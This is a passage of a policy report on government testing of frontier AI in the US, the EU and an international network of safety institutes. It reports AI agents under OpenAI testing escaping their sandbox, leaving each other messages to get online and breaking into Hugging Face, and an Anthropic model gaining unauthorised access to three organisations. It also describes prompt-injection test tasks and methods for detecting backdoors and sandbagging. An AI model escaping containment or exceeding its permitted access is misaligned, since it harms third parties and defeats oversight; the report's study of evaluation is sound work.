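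This would be a good way to catch technical mistakes. It would do less to protect the assessors from political pressure, because they would depend for their funding on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would be better protected if they also reported to Congress, which controls the department's budget.

The federation also wants NIST to publish the qualifications for trusted partners. This would not require a new assessor, and it would let a company refused early access find out why.

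### What the government keeps secret, and why

On 3 August 2026 the White House announced that the framework the order called for was complete, but it did not release the document, the measures used in the tests or the date on which companies would start using the framework (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). An official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

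Keeping some of this secret makes sense for security reasons. If the test tasks became public, developers could train their models on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would mean little. A hostile government could learn from detailed results which model was worth stealing and what it could do. Companies also hand over trade secrets, and the order includes a promise to protect them. Attackers could even use a list of trusted partners to find out which organisations held an unreleased model.

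These reasons do not justify withholding everything. AISI publishes scores without publishing all of its tasks. Publishing the criteria for choosing partners would reveal much less than publishing their names, and it is hard to see how an attacker could use a statement of the framework's legal basis. In its *Complaint* (2026), which began a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act, the non-profit organisation Protect Democracy asked for the framework's text, participants and terms, and said that it was not seeking the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

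Protect Democracy requested the records from four agencies in August and sued on 1 September, but the government has released almost nothing. Two weeks after the suit, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported that the White House science office had handed over 132 pages with nearly everything blacked out. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House cyber office then declined to produce key documents. *White House withholds AI testing framework records* (Reed, 2026) reports that the cyber office withheld all 30 of its records, partly on national security grounds.

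Protect Democracy alleges that the government shared the secret framework with a select group of AI developers. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that open-source developers were largely left out of this preview. Small companies may therefore have to compete without knowing rules that their larger rivals know. Stan also reports that a coalition from the left and the right wants the document published. The secrecy affects other governments too. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, lists among the unknowns whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, that might help to explain Washington's request that September to keep new models from AISI.

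CAISI also stopped publishing its own reports on what leading models could do. In June, Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, wrote that the administration had told it to stop. Congress began asking for an explanation in August. The centre still publishes some material. NIST lists its guidance on preparing for incidents during training and testing, and an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August. There is also a draft guide, open for comment until February 2027, to measuring "uplift", the extra help a person gets from an AI system. Outsiders can therefore learn how the centre thinks a test should work, but not what it found when it tested the leading American models.

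### Closer to the White House

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, citing The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions were made. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI staff to report informally to one of its offices.

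Critics fear that the White House could politicise the centre's work and that someone might alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Supporters of the move argue that an agency close to the president could gain prominence and perhaps money. The coordination explanation is plausible, since the order divides the work among several departments and gives CAISSI's parent agency only an advisory role. A testing centre whose staff can brief the president's advisers directly may have more effect than one whose reports pass through a cabinet department.

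Neither side can yet prove its case. The Associated Press reported in November that the budget was still $10 million, so the money had not arrived. No one has shown that the White House changed a finding, but without published reports, outsiders could not tell if it did. The instruction to stop publishing reportedly came in June, four months before the plan to move the centre's officials became public, so returning them to the Commerce Department would not by itself bring the reports back.

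Political control of a public agency can be legitimate, because voters elect a president partly to direct the government. Deciding whether to restrict a model means weighing security against commerce and freedom, and scientists have no special authority to do that. But it is dangerous for the people making that decision to control the evidence as well. A president who can suppress or rewrite a finding does not have to defend overruling it, as they would if it were published. An informal reporting line makes this harder to detect, because Congress cannot easily establish who gave an unwritten instruction.

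In October, Trump added a new group to the chain of command. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported that the director of national intelligence would lead it and that its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary. In September, Trump had asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. According to ABC News, the administration has not said how it will monitor whether they comply.

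### The order to withdraw Anthropic's models

On 12 June, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau sent Anthropic a directive, ten days after the president signed an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement. Protect Democracy says the directive gave the company 90 minutes to comply and led to the worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The government had never used this authority to control access to an AI model. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos 5. Everyone lost access, presumably because Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans in 90 minutes. The government first restored Mythos 5 to a limited group of trusted partners, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models.

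Little is publicly known about the evidence for the directive. The Congressional Research Service refers to a model "showing advanced cyber capabilities", but neither its briefing nor Protect Democracy's complaint cites a test result. The government would need to show that Mythos 5 could do something dangerous, whereas for Fable 5 it would need to show that ordinary users could use a dangerous ability despite the safeguards.

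A security concern is credible, given AISI's cyber tests of Mythos Preview and the British peer's claim that the institute had bypassed the newer models' safeguards. But AISI's published results measure what a model can do with its cyber filters off. They do not show why these two models had to be withdrawn within 90 minutes or what made them safe enough to return 18 days later.

Some critics suspect that the government acted because of an existing quarrel with Anthropic. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but notes that the Defense Department had been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February and was trying to label the company a "supply chain risk". Later in June, the government asked OpenAI, with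 which it had no such quarrel, to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. OpenAI agreed, and in July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a wider release. The request suggests that the government had a broader worry about cyber abilities and was not acting only on its quarrel with Anthropic, though it does not show that the evidence against Anthropic's models was good.

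Hardly anyone could check the classified test. Anthropic knew its own models, but it had not seen the test and so could not respond to it. A court could have asked the government for its reasons, but the controls ended before most lawsuits would have got far. CAISI had the right skills, but the administration had reportedly just told it to stop publishing. AISI had tested both models and could have compared its results with American ones if the US government had shared them. Congress can demand classified briefings, and the Center for American Progress called for hearings.

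The episode also raised doubts about whether the testing was voluntary. Soon after the request to OpenAI, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded that the testing programme was in effect an involuntary licensing system. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that seldom agrees with the foundation on regulation, reached the same conclusion. Both argue that a company that has seen a competitor lose its best models is not really free to refuse a request. The White House disputes this. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that an official denied that the White House approves releases by private companies.

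Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system", but agrees with Anthropic that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. The criticism is fair even if the security concern was real, because a company cannot prepare for a test without knowing the standard. If the government acts only after launch, it also loses the chance to find problems beforehand.

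### Two bills that would give evaluators legal powers

Congress could replace these arrangements with a statute. *The strongest AI bills yet*, which Transformer published in December 2026, describes two proposals that would give government evaluators a firm legal position. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Both would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. A third proposal, the FRONTIER Act, sets no binding federal safety standards. None of the three was law as of 4 December.

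The MONITOR Act would give evaluators the most influence just before release. A developer that refused to provide a model, or provided it too late for proper testing, could not get approval to sell it. This would address CAISSI's current reliance on agreements that depend on goodwill. But approval before release comes too late for some dangers. OpenAI was still testing its agents internally when they broke into Hugging Face in July.

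Evaluators inside a company could watch a model during that earlier stage and see failed tests and internal disagreements that the company might leave out of an application for approval. But they would work every day among the developer's staff, which is how cultural capture tends to begin. A regulator could limit this risk by rotating them between companies. The draft would also go further than the MONITOR Act by making developers liable for harm that their models' unintended actions caused to third parties, and by letting the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028.

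Both bills would strengthen evaluators against companies, but placing the regulator in the Commerce Department would do little to protect it from the president. The commerce secretary invited two White House officials to help manage CAISI. A power to approve releases would make White House influence over the regulator more valuable. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who holds back one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which his family has invested. The Center would let the president restrict a model temporarily, but only with mandatory disclosure, a right to challenge the restriction in court and possibly a vote in Congress to overturn it.

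## The EU AI Office: legal powers and the means to use them

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has held many of the powers that the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would create in the US. It can demand documents from a developer, test a model itself, call for the model to be changed or withdrawn, and impose fines. Unlike the MONITOR Act, the European law does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model.

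The AI Office's powers come from the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. They apply to general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, also have to assess and reduce the risks. *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, reproduced by Springlex, gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce these duties and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. The office is part of the Commission, so the same institution judges models and decides on penalties.

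### How a case proceeds

A case can start with the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts recruited by the European Commission. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel must give facts and reasons, which can include information it gathered on its own initiative, according to ai-act-law.eu. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) adds that a simple majority of members must agree, which means 31 votes on a full panel. This stops a few alarmed members from triggering an investigation, but it also means that specialists who see a danger in their own field must persuade colleagues who know less about it. An alert allows the Commission to use its powers but does not require it to.

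The AI Office can also demand documents and information under Article 91 without waiting for an alert. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of the enforcement system and notes that a company faces a fine if it fails to respond or gives an incomplete or misleading answer. The fine gives companies a reason to answer accurately, but officials who have only documents may struggle to check the answers.

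The European Commission's *Article 92* gives the office two grounds for testing a model. The office can test a model to check that the developer is complying with the Act, but only if the documents have proved insufficient. It can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, without evidence of a breach. Either way, it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about internal tests and safeguards. The Commission's request for access must then state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for refusing.

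The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of procedural rules from July, details these powers of access, none of which AISI has by law. The Commission can ask for the source code, the weights, the servers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test, as well as every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators did, which helps keep the test questions secret.

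The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the evaluation. It may choose them through an open call, from a standing list or directly from the scientific panel, and the developer can object to the choice. When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, along with any contract with a developer in at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically rule an expert out. The field is so small that a strict ban might leave few people to appoint.

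If an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request measures to reduce it. The Commission can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer may offer its own commitments, which the Commission can make binding. The July rules also let the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and a first look suggests an infringement.

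Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The developer can see the documents behind the findings, with redactions to protect other companies' secrets. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose the fine, and each investigative step restarts that period, up to a normal limit of ten years. Companies replace their leading models within months, so the emergency power may do more than a fine to protect the public from a particular model. Neither Article 92 nor the July rules requires the Commission to publish the results of its evaluations.

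### What the Code of Practice requires

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers tests that companies arrange with outside evaluators. Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers can sign the Code or comply with the Act in another way.

According to Charnock and colleagues, the Code requires companies that sign it to give evaluation teams adequate staff and, for most systemic risks and methods, at least 20 working days. Where the risk and the method call for it, the company must also provide training data, test sets, past results, the document describing how the model should behave and the standing instructions the model receives before a user's question. Evaluators must assess how well the safeguards withstand attempts to defeat them. For monitoring after release, the company must give outside evaluators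 the versions of the model with the fewest safeguards and the model's written reasoning.

The Code requires "appropriate" access but does not list what evaluators should get. It refers to three standards: best practice, meaning the techniques developers generally accept as best; the state of the art, which goes beyond that; and processes more innovative still. If every company gives evaluators little access, a standard based on accepted practice will stay low.

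### Three levels of access

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels to match those standards, based on their own unofficial interpretation of the Code.

Access Level 1 combines black-box access with limited information, and the paper considers it the minimum under the Code. Evaluators can remove the safeguards, read the model's reasoning and prompt versions from different stages of training. They could find out whether a model can give dangerous instructions without its safeguards, and whether known jailbreaks work. They could easily miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger, because they could find the trigger only by chance. The paper suggests this level for minor updates and low-risk models. It is inconsistent about time, describing evaluators at this level as too rushed to design their own tests, while its list gives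 them at least 20 working days, the same as at the next level.

Access Level 2 adds grey-box access, which lets evaluators fine-tune the model, see word probabilities, change how the model chooses among possible words and observe how the filters respond. They also learn in detail how the company ran its own tests. They could restore suppressed abilities, measure rare failures and find which attacks a filter misses. They would still lack a full view of the model's internal workings, so they could miss signs that it was deliberately underperforming. They also could not compare the company's claims with its complete test records.

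The paper recommends Level 2 for models that are much more capable than their predecessors, and argues that companies could provide it now. Companies have already granted parts of it. OpenAI has offered fine-tuning, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American institutes filter scores and details of how their safeguards work. These examples show that each part is feasible, but not that a company would grant them all together before a launch.

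Access Level 3 gives evaluators white-box access, more than 20 working days, a detailed breakdown of the training data and the company's full internal reports. They could use the model's internals to compute attacks and look for signs of sandbagging, and could check whether the company had reported its own results fairly. But when the paper appeared, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model, and the evidence that they work came from open models. Even at this level, a company may change the model during the evaluation, so that the findings describe a version that nobody will use.

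The July rules let the Commission demand at least this much access to a model for its own evaluations, whatever level a company has given evaluators under the Code.

### Staff, computing power and the ability to check

A right to see a model's weights is useful only to people who can analyse them. Article 92 and the July rules do not set a number of evaluators or a computing budget, or create a fund to pay for tests. The 60 panel members have expertise, but their main role is to advise, and the Commission must appoint them separately to run an evaluation. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. It has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other developers' models. These channels cost much less than a laboratory and could help evaluators decide where to look.

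The July rules partly solve the problem of computing power. The Commission can specify the speed and capacity of the access a developer must provide, so evaluators could run long tests on the developer's own servers. Longer tests could change the results considerably, as AISI found when it raised its token limits. But the rules do not settle who pays for the computing. The office would also depend on the developer to keep the servers working, even with logging switched off.

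Evaluators also need a safe place to test AI systems, as AISI's accident in July showed. The rules require outside experts to protect confidential information but set no standard for keeping an AI agent inside a test environment.

In November several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders about this weakness. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises their letter. The signatories argued that the law's most demanding obligations depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and test results. The groups want stricter enforcement, and someone who worked at one of them, Pour Demain, helped write the access taxonomy. Still, their objection is sound, because under the Act a developer assesses its own model first.

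### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission asked about cyber security, safety and copyright.

By then two incidents had given the office a difficult first case. OpenAI's agents had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies gave the office documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner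 responsible for technology, said in October that the office's first requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring how people use models. One security question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

In a later request, the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices, Uuk reports. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The companies can report only the incidents they noticed. Members of the scientific panel had told Virkkunen that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), another account of the Euronews report.

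An evaluation under Article 92 could test some of those answers. Evaluators could put the same model in a sealed simulation and see whether it tried to break out again, much as AISI did after its own incident. The office would still need the companies' records to reconstruct what happened in the summer.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, writes that the investigations could open in December or be delayed until January, and that a fine could reach 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not accused either company of breaking the law.

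### Whether the law covers an escape from a test

The companies' best defence may be that the Act does not apply. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified whether it applies as the central legal question. Springlex's *Article 75 Mutual assistance, market surveillance and control of general-purpose AI systems* quotes the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market".

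Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing. He considers it a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent has escaped from a test. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could once a model escaped and affected the EU market. Euronews reported that the Commission compares the case to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The Hugging Face break-in affected customers in the EU.

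Scannell's reading fits the wording of the Act better. The exemption depends on whether the company has placed the model on the market, not on where the model does damage, and a company that loses control of an agent has not offered it to anyone. The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the law better, since an escaped model can harm Europeans whether or not it was for sale. But even on that reading, the Act becomes enforceable only after the model escapes, which is too late to prevent the escape.

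Bloomberg's sources described a different approach, which would treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This could work if the Commission tied the failure to a model the company already sold in Europe. If any of the agents ran on a released model, the exemption as worded would not protect that model. The formal requests could show which versions the companies were using.

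Timing might also make a fine difficult, because OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, before the Commission could fine anyone under these rules. A case would be safer if it concerned risk assessment that was still weak after 2 August, rather than the break-in alone.

### Whether governments put capacity before obligations

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compared the EU with 19 other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own. It found that when these governments deal with models directly, they build the capacity to observe them rather than impose duties on developers. Only 22 per cent of the provisions it identified were in binding law. Almost no evaluation body had the power to act on its findings, and no jurisdiction in the sample outside the EU legally required developers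 to evaluate their models.

This partly supports the claim that governments have built capacity and left obligations for later. The study describes the rules as they stood on 30 July 2026, so it cannot show that governments chose to build capacity first or that they intend to add obligations later. It also counts provisions, and the number of provisions is little evidence of whether an evaluation body has the staff to do its job. Britain, where ministers wanted to build expertise first, fits the claim better than most. Kenya and Nigeria may not fit it for long, since both are drafting demanding obligations for developers.

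The EU, by contrast, started by writing duties into law in 2024. It gave developers time to prepare and began enforcement in August 2026, when campaigners were still asking it for the means to verify what companies declare. The AI Office can demand a model without relying on developers' goodwill, as AISI did unsuccessfully in September. But until it runs its own tests, it has to judge companies mainly on evidence they supply.

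Some critics doubt that the EU will remain an exception in practice. Schwab and colleagues cite Anton Leicht, who argues that the EU has repeatedly delayed the Act, that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile, and that governments without such developers should concentrate on how people use AI. The August requests are evidence against the prediction that the Commission would not enforce the rules at all. But asking questions is much easier than ordering a powerful American company to withdraw a model, which the Commission has not yet had to do.

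## Joint testing by several governments: who designs the tests and who runs them

Most governments have neither a laboratory like AISI's nor the European Commission's power to demand access to a model, but they can test models jointly with better-equipped governments. Since November 2024 the main forum for this has been an international network of public institutes from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya (the only African member), Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the EU.

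The network has published three joint testing exercises. In each one, the members mainly wanted to learn how to test models, and scoring the models was a secondary aim.

### What the three exercises tested

The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download, for the pilot in late 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that their scores on the same primary-school maths problems differed by more than five percentage points. The teams compared their code and found differences in how it read the model's answers and how long it let those answers be. Once they had fixed this, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 per cent, almost the same as the American one. On a reading test, the American score was nearly ten points higher than the British one, after the American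 team had asked the model to reason in steps and spent longer on its instructions. Staff who have taken part in a joint test know to ask about such choices, which a government cannot see if it only reads published scores.

The second exercise, in February 2025, compared languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how members translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore ran the tests in every language on its own software, Moonshot, and wrote the guide that reviewers in each country used to judge the answers. On average, the reviewers accepted 85 per cent of one model's answers and 74 per cent of the other's, but in Swahili the gap reached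 31 percentage points. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, especially against jailbreaks, although both models protected privacy less well in English than in other languages.

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that Singapore led tests of fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, while the UK led tests of cyber abilities. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others the request was innocent, but a file the agent opened contained an instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. One agent passed about 46 per cent of the tasks and the other about 23 per cent.

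The pass rate mixes safety with competence. An agent could fail a harmless task because it could not use the tools, or pass a dangerous one because it did not understand the malicious instruction. One agent leaked information less often in Farsi than in English, and the Canadian team that analysed the Farsi results suspected that the agent was worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi. The team expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable, so a government that relied on this score could misjudge the next model.

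In the cyber tests, doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. But a year later, AISI found that higher limits produced large gains with newer models. A small institute therefore cannot choose a token limit once and keep it.

### Where automated scoring failed

Human reviewers are expensive, so evaluators often have a second language model judge the answers. In the February exercise, the automated judge disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9 per cent of Japanese answers and 15 per cent of Telugu ones. It often accepted answers that gave harmful information after an opening warning. In one case, a user who had a named man's hair asked about running a DNA test on it. The automated judge accepted the reply because it was factual and included a warning, but the human reviewer rejected it because its tone and detail encouraged the user.

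Agents proved harder to judge. Seah and colleagues used two automated judges, which disagreed with the reviewers on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. In most categories, disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. In Swahili it was almost 40 per cent, about twice the rate in French or Korean. The developer of one judge said it supported only English. Both judges were usually too lenient, so a government that relied on them would have thought the agents safer than its reviewers did.

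Adan and colleagues are only partly right that these tools, built by the institutes that ran the tests, worked worst on the languages of participants with the least control over them. The network has no Indian member, and in February the judge did worst in Japanese, although Japan helped lead that exercise. Scarce training data more likely explains the poor results in languages such as Telugu and Swahili. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) lists similar failures outside the network, including an automated judge that rarely agreed with people on answers in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi.

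Reviewers need to know local law and culture as well as the language. Canada's institute judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law and the norms of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to get the model to infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada. The Canadian team asked the network to take regional law and culture into account when choosing future prompts.

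### Authority over the design and over the resources

In November 2026 Adan and colleagues proposed the PAAI framework (power, access, adequacy and independence) for describing who controls an evaluation. Power has two parts. Design authority is the right to decide what to test, what counts as harm and how to score the results. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, funding and models that the test needs.

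Access means the terms on which an evaluator gets those resources, including how long they last and whether it runs the models itself or only studies results from elsewhere. Adequacy means that the evaluation is rigorous and fits the place it is meant to inform. Independence means that the evaluator can do its work, and keep doing it, without anyone else's approval.

The two parts of power combine in four ways:

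| Arrangement | Evaluator designs the test? | Evaluator controls the resources? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained independence | Yes | Yes, at least in part | Sunbird AI in Uganda, which studied speech recognition with about 20 hours of grant-funded computing |
| Dependent innovation | Yes | No | AfroBench, a set of tests in 64 African languages that ran on credits from Google and OpenAI |
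| Execution without design | No | Yes | The EU AI Office, which ran cyber tests in July 2025 that others had designed |
| Extractive collaboration | No, or only in part | No | Kenya's institute in the joint exercises |

The boundaries between these categories depend on judgement. Adan and colleagues give Lelapa AI, a South African company, as their example of constrained independence. It used free computing credits that Microsoft could withdraw. AfroBench also ran on companies' credits, but Adan and colleagues class it as dependent.

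They applied the framework to public documents. They selected the 12 African projects from more than 200 sources, and three researchers classified each project separately, then resolved their disagreements. They also recorded what each member of the network did in each joint exercise. This gave 29 records instead of 30 because the US did not take part in the third exercise. Seven records list no role because the report on the pilot names only its three leaders.

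### Kenya, Canada and the limits of the evidence

The institutes that led the exercises also ran the models. The UK and Singapore led and ran models in all three exercises. Australia ran its own tests in the second and third without leading either, and France, South Korea and the EU AI Office ran some tests in the third. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya or Canada ran a model in any of them.

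Even so, Kenya's part in the design grew. In February 2025 its staff reviewed the Swahili answers and wrote the analysis. By July they had also written ten tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation. Some mentioned M-Pesa, a mobile payment service used in Kenya. Singapore then ran Kenya's tasks on Moonshot and set the scoring method. "Extractive" is a harsh word for Kenya's role, because Kenya had brought a local risk into an international test. But the reports do not show that it could have run the test again alone.

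Canada, a rich country, had much the same role as Kenya. It translated, reviewed and analysed answers in Cantonese and Farsi and helped study the records of the cyber tests. Low national income therefore cannot fully explain Kenya's position. It may still be part of the explanation, because Kenya is the only lower-middle-income country in the network and cannot be compared with a similar member.

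Either country may have preferred to specialise in languages. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from documents whether an institute chose its role or had no alternative, and they plan to interview the participants. The documents also differ on who led the third exercise. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, names Japan as a leader alongside the UK and Singapore. Adan and colleagues list Japan as a contributor that ran no models, so if the Australian account is right, one of the leaders did not run the models.

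Their broader conclusion, that independence follows control over infrastructure, is partly true by definition. Their coding guide defines a project as partially independent if it controls design and publication but depends on infrastructure that someone else can withdraw, so no project in that position could have scored higher. This weakens their argument that the African cases still add something because authority over design alone never gave a team more than partial independence. A stronger test would be whether teams that relied on a company's credits published milder findings about its models, or lost the credits after publishing critical ones.

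### What it would cost to share control

Adan and colleagues want every participant in a joint exercise to lead work on at least one type of harm or family of tasks, including scoring. Each would receive model access and computing power directly, on written terms lasting several years. Organisers would check automated judges in every language. Participants could publish separately and keep using the data and tools they helped build.

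The present division of work saves money and time. When one institute runs all the tests in the same way, technical differences like those that distorted the pilot are not mistaken for differences between languages. In the February exercise, members agreed on their prompts for the cyber tests beforehand and used AISI's Inspect software, which made the review faster, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Members with fluent speakers could meanwhile concentrate on translation and review. If all ten members had run every test, they would have paid for the computing ten times and then had to work out why their results differed.

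Some repetition is worthwhile, though. Singapore's mistaken maths score in the pilot was discovered because two other institutes had run the same test. A compromise that takes little extra work would be for one institute to run everything and for each member to repeat the part in its own language, as Australia and Japan did in February with Mandarin and Japanese.

Repeating a test is easiest with models that anyone can download. The network put the February prompts on Moonshot for public use, so Kenya could repeat the Swahili test on suitable hardware without asking Singapore. The July tests are harder to repeat because the report does not name the models, and one agent and one judge were closed models, which an institute can use only on the developer's terms. Naming the models and putting participants' rights in writing would cost almost nothing. Checking the judges in each language would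 cost little more, because the members already review answers by hand. Supplying every institute with its own computing power would cost the most.

### What a small institute can do by itself

An institute with little money can start with tests that others have written. Inspect and Moonshot include many of them. The network's guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), recommends that evaluators look at the individual questions where they can, and compare automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample. It does not cover red-teaming or tests of agents, and it leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test are good enough. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises more practical advice from France's institute. An evaluator should first work out which decision the test will inform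 and what result would change it, then run light tests and go deeper only if those reveal something.

Some useful work needs very little computing. Kenyan researchers at Qhala used public documents to criticise OpenAI's HealthBench for neglecting tropical diseases and assuming Western clinical practice. South African universities labelled more than 115,000 tweets in five languages for a project called SAfriSenti, using their own computers, paid cloud services and volunteers. Adan and colleagues rate the project's independence as high.

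A government could not learn from either project what a new frontier model can do. Finding that out requires access before release and, for long agent tests, a great deal of computing power. The joint exercises did not provide such early access, because the models they named were already public. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years, but no publicly documented computing power of its own.

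Small members also have limited influence over what the network does next. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Two months later NIST (2026) said that the American centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. The members plan further guidance, particularly on agents, but in October 2026 Adan and colleagues found no published joint exercise later than the one in July 2025.

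## The inquiry into the OpenAI agents' break-in: investigation by invitation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform that had no part in the test. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access, but agents found a way to leave one another messages and got online. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

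The US has a public body that investigates air crashes, but none that does the same for AI incidents. The fullest outside account of the break-in, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came from people OpenAI had invited to investigate. It appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

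### What OpenAI let the investigators see

The Decoder reported that on 28 July METR, a non-profit organisation, called on AI companies to log such incidents and open the most serious ones to independent researchers. The next day METR reached an agreement with OpenAI. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out the investigation at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the records.

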